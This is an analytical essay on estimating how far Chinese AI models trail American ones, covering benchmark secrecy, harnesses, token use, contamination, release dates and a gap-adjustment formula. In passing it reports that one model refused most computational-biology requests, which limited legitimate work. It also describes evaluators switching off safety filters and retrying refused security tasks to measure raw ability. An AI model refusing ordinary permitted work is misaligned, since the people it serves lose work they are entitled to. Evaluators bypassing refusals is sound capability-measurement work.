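A large part of that difference may come from the harness. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves its reasoning between requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's July score of 7.8% came from the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also ran on that harness, its October score was just below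 that of an OpenAI model three months older.

Some American models also score low on ARC-AGI-3. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. A few leading American models score far above nearly all others, so the gap between the two countries' best models is very large, even though many other American models do no better than DeepSeek's.

### Whether to trust a test that outsiders can't see

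Nobody outside CAISI can read PortBench's tasks, so a developer that doubts its score can't check them for errors or unfair requirements. CAISI also has an official role in promoting American AI, which may give developers reason to question its impartiality.

FrontierMath shows that the worry about errors is realistic. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the test's 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total. The faulty problems had been in use for a year or more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier repair, in January, to a grader that had rejected correct answers to one problem. All five model versions that gained from the repair were OpenAI's, so the error had made the American lead look slightly too small.

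Private arrangements can also hide conflicts of interest. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and did not at first explain who owned or could see the data. It promised better disclosure in future. It also had to contact people afterwards, including mathematicians who had contributed problems.

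Another weakness of held-out tests like PortBench is that they are less secret from American developers than from Chinese ones. CAISI downloads open-weight Chinese models and runs them on servers it controls, so their developers never receive the questions. It uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so it has to send every question to outside servers. There is no evidence that either company has trained on PortBench, but any leak would probably make the American lead look too large.

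Keeping test questions secret can also make the results less accurate. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through an American host instead of DeepSeek's own service to protect FrontierMath's questions. The host's service failed so often that Epoch AI had to use a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. The model did equally well on both services on public benchmarks, so the switch probably didn't lower its score.

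Defenders of private tests can point to two partial safeguards. Committing to its tests in advance prevents CAISI from selecting results, though not from designing a test that suits one side. Evaluators can also show that they ran a model properly by reproducing a public result, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. But GPQA-Diamond doesn't involve agents, so matching that score doesn't show that the model was run properly on agent tasks.

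Outsiders can also compare private results with public ones. As on PortBench, American models lead on CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, whose tasks anyone can inspect. Chinese models also trailed on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, which come from organizations with different funding and interests. This agreement makes it unlikely that the American lead is only the result of a defect in PortBench. It is much weaker evidence for the size of the lead, since each test measures something different.

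Publishing some of the tasks would answer more of the objection. Epoch AI has released 12 FrontierMath problems with records of models' attempts, and CAISI has promised a fuller description of PortBench. CAISI could also publish PortBench tasks when it replaces them, or have the full set inspected by an independent body that developers in both countries accept.

### A test that would isolate freshness

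To measure the effect of freshness, an evaluator needs published and unpublished tasks that are otherwise the same. One way is to have the same authors write a large pool of tasks to a single specification and then publish a randomly chosen half. Random choice makes the halves equally hard on average. After developers have trained a new generation of models, the evaluator runs each country's best models on both halves with the same harness and token budget, and calculates

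freshness effect = gap on unpublished tasks − gap on published tasks

Both gaps should be in log-odds or Elo points so that saturation doesn't distort the comparison. If the American model solves 80% of the published tasks and 76% of the unpublished ones, and the Chinese model solves 70% and 60%, the gap is 94 Elo points on the published tasks and 130 on the unpublished ones. The freshness effect is the difference, 36 points. A negative result would mean the American model had gained more from publication.

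This design catches memorized questions but could miss targeting of a benchmark, because the gains Spiesberger and colleagues found extended to unseen questions from the same benchmark. The evaluator would therefore also need tasks that test the same skill in a format developers have not seen.

Random choice can't make that third set equally hard, so the evaluator would have to check its difficulty another way. One way is to compare human success rates and working times. Another is to run older models that finished training before any of the tasks were public. If those models do equally well on two sets, neither set is much harder for models in general. This second check fails if the tasks are so hard that the older models solve almost none of them.

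Small test sets make a freshness effect hard to detect. If scores were like those on PortBench, an evaluator would need about 560 tasks in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 92 Elo points. That is the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro's gaps on PortBench and GPQA-Diamond. Detecting an effect of 200 points with the same probability would require about 120 tasks in each set. ARC-AGI-2's public set has 120 tasks, and the hardest tier of FrontierMath has 43 problems.

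## Disputes over comparing models from different laboratories

Even with fresh tasks and equal token budgets, an evaluator must choose which tests to include, how to run each model, which dates to count from and which models to compare. Each choice can favour one side. Kimi K3 is a good example because its developer, two governments and several commentators all judged it within about a week of its launch in July 2026.

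### Who picks the tests

Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks: 12 for vision, 12 for work as an agent, eight for coding and three for knowledge and reasoning. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, the list has no tests of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, work with very long texts or token efficiency.

A count of wins gives vision a third of the weight and ignores how large each win was. It is also imprecise, because two equally good models would each win between 12 and 23 of the 35 benchmarks about 95% of the time if every benchmark were a coin toss. Kimi K3's 19 wins over GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 over Fable 5 are therefore consistent with a tie on these tests, but its 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are not. Moonshot was more modest than the headlines, conceding in its announcement, which thezvi quotes, that Kimi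 K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier, and contrasted this with a lag of about two months that it had inferred from DeepSeek's benchmark scores. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagreed by two to five months, not the six that CAISI's comparison implies.

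The argument for letting developers choose the tests is that they know what customers will use a model for. Outside tests soon confirmed that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was strong at coding and agent work. The argument against is that developers see the results before deciding which to publish. CAISI avoids this problem by committing to its tests in advance, but it still has to decide which fields to test. Its May evaluation had no vision tests, while Moonshot's list had 12 vision tests but none for cybersecurity.

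CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST describes it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. According to NIST, the plan also directs it to work with leading American developers, so CAISI tests Chinese models against the products of companies it works with. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results, because a large gap makes American companies look good, but an official who wanted tighter controls on China would have reason to report a small one.

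The best check on CAISI comes from Britain's AISI, which matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, the same American model that CAISI had matched it with in cybersecurity. The agreement isn't fully independent, because the two institutes cooperate and CAISI runs its tests with AISI's software. But AISI used its own security tasks, which differ from CAISI's, and it has no duty to promote American AI. CAISI's overall figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro has no such check, because AISI tested only security work.

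Commentators also have interests. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* that many people who shape the discussion have an incentive to play down open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, sees the opposite motive in people who want China to have caught up because it helps them argue against regulating AI. Neither theory predicts opinions very well. OpenAI employees gave Kimi K3 some of its warmest early praise, and one considered it at least equal to the best public models.

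### How the model is run

CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 depended on a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. CAISI reported that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 with the prompt, slightly above DeepSeek V4 Pro's 95.7%, but would have fallen below DeepSeek without it, to between 88% and 93%. That drop equals 210 to 310 Elo points, about the same as the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on that test. The Elo difference is this large partly because the scores are near the maximum.

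Evaluators use a developer's own prompt so that a model doesn't lose marks for its answer format. The objection is that tailoring the prompt to one model makes the comparison less equal, unless every model gets the same treatment. CAISI doesn't say whether it looked for a better prompt for the American models. If it didn't, GLM-5.2 had a small advantage in mathematics.

Evaluators face the same choice with the harness, the agent program that runs the model. CAISI uses one simple harness for every model, so that differences in the results come from the models. But developers train their models to work with particular tools, so a common harness may suit some models better than others. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different harness, which is more than most of the differences between US and Chinese models in any table of results.

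Testing models in the same harness also leaves out part of what customers buy. Cloutier and colleagues ran tests for SemiAnalysis in which GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5, but they report that Opus 4.5 was better to use because Anthropic had spent more effort on the software around it. Someone choosing a coding assistant should therefore compare models in their usual software, but a test of the models themselves should hold the software constant or take each model's best result from several harnesses.

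Developers often use different set-ups for different tests in the same announcement. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai reports that an outside company, Proximal, ran one coding benchmark. Z.ai ran PostTrainBench, which requires an agent to train another model. For this test it used Claude Code, the coding tool made by its American competitor Anthropic, and removed the benchmark's check for forbidden use of outside AI services because the check had raised false alarms. Removing it may well have been justified, but it makes the score harder to compare with results under the original rules.

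Whoever runs an open-weight model also chooses its number format. GLM-5.2 comes in FP16, which stores each weight in 16 bits, and in FP8, which uses eight bits and half the memory but rounds the weights more coarsely. CAISI used FP8 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, so the choice seems fair. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026 to check that neither the compression nor its own set-up had harmed the model's performance.

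That check would detect a serious fault but not a small one. GLM-5.2's GPQA-Diamond score has a standard error of two points, so a loss of three or four points could go unnoticed. Neither test involves agent work, where small losses of accuracy over hundreds of steps could add up. Nobody has published a comparison of the two formats on CAISI's agent tests, so the size of this effect is unknown.

CAISI warns that models might give different results on Chinese developers' own services than on its servers. It couldn't run Kimi K3 on its servers at first because Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, so UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their security tests. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall security ability comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, while the estimates for other models use several benchmarks. The Kimi K3 estimate is therefore less certain, and it would be misleading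 if the model were unusually weak at that kind of task.

### Testing with safeguards switched off

American developers put filters around their models to block dangerous requests. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these filters disabled, although the public versions have them on. It left in place the refusals that American and Chinese developers had trained into their models.

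There is a strong case for working around refusals if the aim is to measure ability. A model that declines to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and counting the refusal as a failure would make the American models look weaker than they are. AISI took the same approach with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, retrying the security tasks it refused until it complied.

Ordinary customers, however, can't buy the unfiltered American models. CAISI separately ran ten exploit-writing tasks with the filters on to see how far each model got before a refusal or a block. GLM-5.2 never refused. On GeneBench-Pro, a test of computational biology, Fable 5 refused most of the requests, according to thezvi. For legitimate work in these fields, a Chinese model could be more useful even if it is months behind in ability. CAISI published no success rates for the filtered models, so its results don't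 show how much the gap would shrink or whether it would reverse.

### Which date counts

Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. The blogger scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would take 11 months to match the model, counting from the April date. Counting from February would make the forecast a little over 12 months. scaling01 chose April because the version in use in February may not have been the final one, and because the dates when other models were first used internally aren't public.

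The effect of counting from completion is easy to state:

lag by completion = lag by release + American delay − Chinese delay

Companies may wait different lengths of time between finishing a model and releasing it. If an American company waits three months and a Chinese one waits two weeks, a five-month lag between their release dates means a lag of about seven and a half months between the dates they finished the models.

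scaling01 thinks that American developers test more thoroughly for safety and that this could add about a month. The White House also has a voluntary 30-day review for new models, which Moonshot didn't use for Kimi K3. But Chinese developers don't always release their models immediately either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it.

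Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays between completing a model and releasing it are not new. They cite delays of 218 days for GPT-4 and 114 days for Fable 5, and adding these to the lag makes China's progress look faster. Epoch AI's figures showed a lag of about 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and adding GPT-4's delay makes it 21 months. Adding Fable 5's delay to Kimi K3's lag of about five months makes it nine. If Chinese delays were negligible in both cases, the lag fell by 12 months measured by completion dates and by nine measured by release dates.

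However, the reply doesn't show that release dates give the right size for the lag. Adding a delay of 114 days would still nearly double Kimi K3's lag. That correction is probably too large, because Kimi K3's closest American matches were GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI may have released much faster than Anthropic released Fable 5.

In July, scaling01 also suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic had finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 and were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Both companies had released those models by September, which makes the suspicion plausible but doesn't show that the models were ready when Kimi K3 came out.

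The right date to count from depends on what the estimate is for. A company can use a finished model for its own research before anyone outside has seen it, so a forecast of which country will build the next generation first should use the completion date. An estimate for customers should use the public release date. An estimate of the risk that criminals will run a model without safeguards should use the date its weights become available, which for Kimi K3 was planned for 11 days after the announcement.

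### Which models stand for a country

Estimates of the gap also depend on whether they count Mythos Preview, which most people can't use. CAISI's May chart covered only publicly released models, but its July results for GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview. Including it made little difference on PortBench, where Mythos Preview scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ExploitBench, it nearly doubled the gap. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, which was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best public model in the table, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview.

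Including restricted models makes sense when assessing national security, since the American government and selected companies could use Mythos Preview. But it may bias the comparison, because outsiders learn about an American company's restricted model only if the company announces it, and a Chinese developer might have an unannounced one. Leaving restricted models out, however, makes China seem to catch up whenever an American company restricts its best model.

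Like many estimates, Lambert's essay switches between comparing open-weight models with closed ones and comparing Chinese models with US ones. Counting only open-weight models can leave out the best Chinese model. In May, the top Chinese model on the ECI was Qwen3.7-Max from Alibaba, which had historically kept its largest models closed. At the frontier's recent rate of progress, leaving it out would have added a little over two months to the estimated Chinese lag.

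The comparison also hides how far American open-weight models trail. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, 177 days behind. China therefore led the US by almost three months among open-weight models, though it trailed overall.

The US result depends on very few companies. When Kimi K3 came out, Lambert ranked Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI and ahead of SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. On that ranking, Moonshot would have been ahead if Google had represented the US. Four months later, Google had the top model on Arena's text ranking. Comparing the best model from each country avoids having to choose a company and is the right way to measure the frontier, but it doesn't show how many companies could take over if the leader fell behind.

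### Whether distillation explains uneven scores

Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored only 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could be the reason. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained a model on Claude's answers would get many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploits. The resulting model would match Claude on common tests but fall short on tasks those answers didn't cover.

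The explanation fits the security results but not some others. Fable 5 also refuses most GeneBench-Pro requests, yet Kimi K3 scored higher than Opus and GPT-5.5 on that test. Kimi K3 was far behind on FrontierMath, and Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics. A simpler explanation is that Kimi K3 is weaker on several kinds of very hard problems.

Estimates of how much distillation contributed are guesses. Lambert thinks it played a relatively small part at most. Mowshowitz thinks it clearly contributed but accounts for nowhere near all of the gains. The researcher Gavin Leech, whom Mowshowitz quotes, attributed 15% of Kimi K3's unusually large benchmark gains to distillation from Claude, 25% to benchmark targeting, and only 10% to general ability that would carry over to unfamiliar tasks. No experiment supports these percentages, and distillation can also teach a model skills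 that do carry over. Testing a model on new tasks is more useful for estimating the gap than establishing where its training data came from.

### Two judgements of Kimi K3

Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. Lambert put the gap at three to five months, down from the six to nine people had been debating. Both wrote within days of the launch, when Moonshot's servers were overloaded and few people had used the model much.

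Mowshowitz noted that Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced a little over three months earlier. That makes the gap at least that long, or almost five months if counted from February. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score, which put it on the existing Chinese trend line, suggested a gap of about six months. Mowshowitz also expected the model to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, because Moonshot ran all the benchmarks at maximum effort and early users often found the model less reliable than its scores suggested.

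Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and work as an agent, than in pre-training, which gives it most of its knowledge. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the model lagged by about eight months, based on how well it did mathematics without writing out any reasoning. If this is right, good post-training can hide a weaker base model on familiar tasks, but the weakness should show up on unusual ones.

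Lambert relied more on the public results. Kimi K3 ranked second on an index from the testing company Vals AI, third on the Artificial Analysis index and first on Arena's test of web-page coding. Lambert also gave reasons to think the progress was real. Moonshot reported that its training had become about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2, and Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips for training. These reasons explain how Moonshot could have caught up, but not by how many months, and Lambert didn't calculate the range of three to five months.

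Lambert had earlier been more cautious about this kind of evidence. 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*, a summary of one of Lambert's essays, quotes the view that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. 4o4-ai's *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* summarizes another, which criticizes the Artificial Analysis index for hiding differences between abilities. If accepted, both points would raise Lambert's estimate towards Mowshowitz's.

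The two ranges overlap at four to five months, and much of the remaining difference comes from what each writer compared. Lambert put Fable 5 at the top of his ranking of the best models and left out Mythos Preview, while Mowshowitz included it and tried to estimate practical ability. Later measurements don't clearly favour either writer. The September ECI and AISI's simulated network both gave lags close to Lambert's range, but the lag on FrontierMath was longer than even Mowshowitz's median guess.

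## How to apply both adjustments to one estimate

In thezvi, Mowshowitz roughly adjusted for both token use and how new the tests were when judging Kimi K3. Writing such adjustments as numbers shows how much each one matters and which are based on evidence.

The formula below combines them. It is an illustrative synthesis, not a published method.

adjusted gap = observed gap + β × ln(Chinese tokens / US tokens) + (Chinese score inflation − US score inflation)

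lag in months = adjusted gap / monthly growth

All the terms are in log-odds, and one unit of log-odds is about 174 Elo points.

| Input | Meaning | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | US model's log-odds of success minus the Chinese model's | Fit an IRT model, or convert two scores on the same test |
| Chinese and US tokens | Average tokens each model used per task on that test | Record them during the run, including failed attempts |
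| β | Log-odds a model gains when its tokens rise by a factor of 2.72 (a doubling is worth 0.69β) | Run one model at several effort settings |
| Score inflation | Log-odds a model gains from having seen the test or trained for it | Compare with an equally hard test it couldn't have prepared for |
| Monthly growth | Log-odds the US frontier gains each month | Fit a trend line to frontier models on the same scale |

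The inflation terms follow from a model by Esposito and Zhang, in which a score is the sum of true quality, random noise and a systematic bias that includes contamination and targeting. Subtracting one model's score from another's leaves the difference in quality plus the difference in bias, so only the difference in bias needs correcting. In the same model, noise doubles when a test's validity halves. The formula can remove a stale test's bias but not this added noise.

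### A worked example

Suppose a US model leads a Chinese one by 150 Elo points, and the US frontier gains 50 points a month. The raw lag is three months. (The growth rate is realistic. CAISI's May figures, 460 points and about eight months, imply a little under 60 a month.)

The Chinese model used three times as many tokens as the US model. With β at 0.3, the token term is 0.3 × ln 3, or 0.33, which is 57 Elo points. The Chinese score is also inflated by 0.2 more than the US score, which is another 35 points. Adding both to the unadjusted gap of 150 points gives an adjusted gap of 242 points, or a lag of 4.8 months.

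The next table changes two of the inputs and keeps the rest.

| Chinese inflation minus US inflation | Lag with β = 0.1 | Lag with β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 4.1 months | 4.8 months |
| 0 | 3.4 months | 4.1 months |
| −0.2 | 2.7 months | 3.4 months |

The same two test scores give estimates from 2.7 to 4.8 months. The token term can also change sign. If the Chinese model had used a third as many tokens as the US one, the 4.8-month estimate would fall to 2.6 months.

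### What β might be

Three sources allow a rough calculation of β, although none reports it in this form. Du and colleagues give GPT-5.5's accuracy and token use at each effort setting. *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a Chinese model's accuracy on MMMU, a test with images, as the limit on its thinking rises from about 1,000 tokens to 16,000. The third source is AISI's example from security tasks.

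| Model and test | Change in tokens | Change in success rate | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OckBench | low to medium effort (2.9 times) | 75% to 86% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5, OckBench | medium to xhigh effort (2.8 times) | 86% to 90% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-R1V3, MMMU | limit of 1,000 to 2,000 | 61.6% to 67.7% | 0.39 |
| Skywork-R1V3, MMMU | limit of 8,000 to 16,000 | 75.2% to 76.0% | 0.06 |
| AISI's security example | 2 million to 50 million in total | 5% to 30% | 0.65 |

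So 0.3 is plausible, but an analyst could defend a value twice as large or close to zero. Using 0.67 instead of 0.3 in the worked example would more than double the token term.

For the two models tested at several levels, β falls as they write more. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes this with a curve that levels off:

accuracy = ceiling × share of the ceiling reached at this token limit

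The share rises towards 1 as the token limit increases, and in the version the paper adopts, it can be interpreted as the chance that a solution fits within the limit. Tripling the limit from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens may therefore help a great deal, while tripling it from 30,000 to 90,000 may barely help. This means a single β is reliable only within the range of token counts where it was measured.

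The analyst needs the β of the model whose score is being adjusted. That is the Chinese model's β when estimating how it would do with fewer tokens, and the US model's when estimating how it would do with more. If the US model's curve has already levelled off, the second method gives a smaller adjustment than the first. Both are legitimate, but the first estimates the gap at the US model's token use and the second at the Chinese model's.

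Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, ran 11 models at several effort settings on 820 original problems. For the models that gained most, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raising effort from low to high increased ability by 0.6 to 0.9 units. If they wrote about six times as much at high effort, as GPT-5.5 did on OckBench, β would be roughly 0.3 to 0.5. This range is also approximate because each GIM problem has its own slope, so a unit of ability isn't exactly a unit of log-odds. GPT-5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from effort settings above high.

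The gains also varied by type of problem. Raising effort from low to medium added 0.42 on spatial and intuitive problems but 0.17 on problems about following constraints. A β estimated from a mathematics test could therefore be badly wrong for office work.

Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones is an unreliable way to estimate β. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 answers from a small DeepSeek model and found twice as many thinking tokens in the wrong answers as in the right ones. This pattern implies a negative β, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because hard problems tend to produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

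The same caution applies to *AcademiClaw* (2026), which tested six models on 80 agent tasks. The two that used the most tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese MiniMax M2.7, didn't score better on the tasks where they used more. That could mean β is near zero for these agents, or that they used more tokens on harder tasks. Only varying the token budget on the same tasks can distinguish these explanations.

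### What score inflation might be

GIM also shows how hard it is to detect a small difference in inflation. It split its 820 problems into 615 to publish and 205 to keep private, but tested the models while all 820 were still private, so no model could have trained on either part. The typical model's measured ability still differed by 0.13 between the two parts, and for one model in 20 the difference was 0.45 or more. An inflation difference of 0.2, as in the worked example, would be indistinguishable from that noise unless the test were much larger.

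*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the effect much higher. It compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If the worked example's 150-point gap doubled on private tests, and inflation caused all of the increase, the inflation difference would be 0.86 instead of 0.2.

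Inflation is unlikely to be the only cause, since the two sets contain different tests. According to the post, the outside hosts that private testers use for Chinese models can also make those models look worse than they are. The factor of two also compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with US ones.

Luck also inflates scores at the top of a leaderboard, since the leading model is likely to have been lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect and corrects for it. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. It also identifies a leading group of 13 models that the test can't reliably tell apart. On a smaller test of airline customer service, the correction lowers the leader's score by 3.1 points.

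The first of those corrections is only about 9 Elo points, and it partly cancels if luck raised the scores of both countries' best models. Luck could raise the Chinese score more, because China has many companies with similar scores and the highest one is chosen after the results are in.

### Counting a correction twice

An evaluator who has run both models on a fresh test doesn't need the inflation term. Suppose the gap is 150 points on an old test and 185 on a new one of equal difficulty. The estimated inflation difference is 35 points, and adding it to 150 gives 185, the gap already measured on the new test. Similarly, if both models have results at the same token count, the gap between them needs no token term. The formula is useful only when the direct measurement is missing and the correction must come from another source.

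CAISI's PortBench is the clearest case for adding neither adjustment, because its tasks are unpublished and each model is limited to 1 million weighted tokens. Z.ai also specified "similar token consumption" in its own claim about GLM-5.2's coding ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was about 134 Elo points behind Opus 4.8. Adding the 57 and 35 points from the worked example would increase that gap by about two-thirds, to 226, without any new evidence.

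Models can still use different numbers of tokens under the same limit. If the limit were a million tokens, and GLM-5.2 typically finished with 600,000 and Opus 4.8 with 200,000, neither would reach it, but GLM-5.2 would use three times as many. The result needs no adjustment for token use if the question is what each model can do within a million tokens, but comparing them at equal token use would still require adjusting for the remaining difference.

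*AvalancheBench* (2026) avoids a similar problem when measuring what AI systems cost to run. It multiplies the tokens a system uses by a factor for the underlying model's ability, so that a system doesn't look cheap just because it uses a stronger model. The factor comes from Arena scores at the lowest reasoning effort available, because scores at maximum effort would already include the benefit of extra tokens, which the measure counts separately. Similarly, a gap estimate shouldn't combine an observed gap at maximum effort with a token ratio at medium effort.

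### Growth and correlated errors

Dividing the adjusted gap by monthly growth can also be inconsistent. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI scores began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If frontier models improved partly by using more tokens, the growth rate includes an effect that the adjusted gap leaves out.

To treat both in the same way, an analyst can also adjust the growth rate:

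growth at constant tokens = monthly growth − β × monthly rise in ln(tokens)

Du and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that reasoning models' answers were getting about five times longer each year. With β at 0.3, this lengthening accounts for 7 of the 50 Elo points gained each month in the worked example. At constant token use, Elo therefore grows by 43 points a month, and the lag increases from 4.8 months to 5.6.

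However, that estimate dates from 2025, and some newer models use fewer tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens on OckBench as Opus 4.6. If the frontier's token use were halving every year, growth at constant tokens would be 53 points a month and the lag would be 4.6 months. An analyst therefore needs token counts for the older American models as well as for the two models being compared.

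The measured growth in scores can also be inflated. If each new American model has trained on more material resembling an old test, scores on that test rise faster than capability, and dividing the score gap by that growth rate makes the estimated lag too short.

The errors in the inputs are also related. A model that has memorized an answer may not have to work it out, so contamination can reduce its token count while raising its score. An analyst who missed the contamination would underestimate both the Chinese model's score inflation and its normal token use, and both mistakes would make the gap look too small. Memorization also makes β look lower, because extra tokens don't help with a question whose answer is memorized.

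Suppose the standard errors are 40 Elo points for the observed gap, 20 for the token term and 35 for inflation. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the total is 57 points, or 1.1 months. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 95 points, or 1.9 months. Both are large compared with the estimated lag of 4.8 months, and neither includes error in the growth rate.

### Kimi K3, input by input

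The observed gap is the best-known input for Kimi K3, whose unadjusted lag on the ECI was 4.4 to 5.3 months at launch.

The growth rate is also known if the analyst uses Epoch AI's figure for the whole frontier, 14 ECI points a year. For single companies, scaling01 calculated 14.3 points a year for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic (18.1 without Mythos Preview). A five-point gap equals 4.3 months at the frontier's rate but 2.4 months at Anthropic's 25-point rate.

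The token ratio is available for only some comparisons. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 used 2.4 times as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol when both scored 44. For the values of β in the table above, this ratio gives a token term of roughly 10 to 100 Elo points in the American model's favour.

That range doesn't apply to the ECI, where the nearest models were GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Adjusting the ECI lag would require their token use relative to Kimi K3 on the ECI's benchmarks, and that figure is missing. scaling01 thinks the ECI lag is too short because it leaves out token efficiency. This is plausible, but OpenAI's Pro models use extra computation on each answer, so Kimi K3 might even use fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 Pro.

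β for Kimi K3 was impossible to measure at launch, when the model had only one effort setting. After Moonshot added a low setting, Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from 44 to 30. The token count for that setting comes from a different version of the index, so combining the two would give only a rough β of about 0.4.

Even a good estimate of β in log-odds would be hard to apply to the ECI, because Epoch AI fits a separate curve to each benchmark. The worked example's token term of 0.33 equals 4.1 ECI points (3.5 months) on WeirdML but 1.6 points (1.3 months) on ARC-AGI.

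The amount of inflation is mostly unknown. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 lists both the size of the training data and Moonshot's collection method as undisclosed. The model's similar scores on public and semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles suggest that memorizing the public ones added less than about 0.4 log-odds to its public score. That limit applies to one test and doesn't cover training on similar puzzles.

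The evidence on American models is no clearer. Epoch AI checked whether OpenAI's access to FrontierMath had helped GPT-5.4 Pro and estimated an effect of +0.4 log-odds on the easier tiers and −1.3 on the hardest, but neither was statistically significant. It is therefore unknown whether Kimi K3's scores are inflated more or less than those of its closest American matches.

UK AISI and CAISI limited Kimi K3's tokens in their simulated network attack, so that result already reflects the limit and doesn't need correcting for it again. But the test covers only security work, so it can't supply the missing inputs for a general estimate. The evidence doesn't support an adjusted overall lag for Kimi K3, even to the nearest month. The unadjusted estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months should stand, with a warning that either correction could raise or lower it by an unknown amount.

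### What a report of a gap should state

Small omissions can make two results impossible to reconcile. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench in its report of 8 July. In their assessment of Kimi K3, first published on 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark and did not explain the difference.

A reader can check and adjust an estimate if the report that contains it gives:

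- the name, version and size of each test, when its tasks became public (if they have), and when the evaluator ran it
- the exact version of each model, its number format if it is open-weight, and whether the public can use it
- the effort setting, prompt and harness for each model, and any safeguards the evaluator switched off
- the average input, cached and output tokens per task, with failed attempts included, and how the evaluator counted them
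- the limit on tokens, messages or time, which tokens count towards it, and how often each model reached it
- the dates from which the lag runs, and whether they are dates of completion, announcement or release
- the method for turning scores into months, including the statistical model, the growth rate, the margin of error and any corrections already made

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 meets much of this standard. It states the model's number format, the prompt for the mathematics tests, the harness and the token limits, and gives a standard error for nearly every score. It also explains the trend line, which CAISI fits to each country's frontier models from OpenAI's o1 onwards, using 15 benchmarks and 35 models. It doesn't give the number of tokens each model used or how often each one reached the limit, which a reader would need to calculate a token term.
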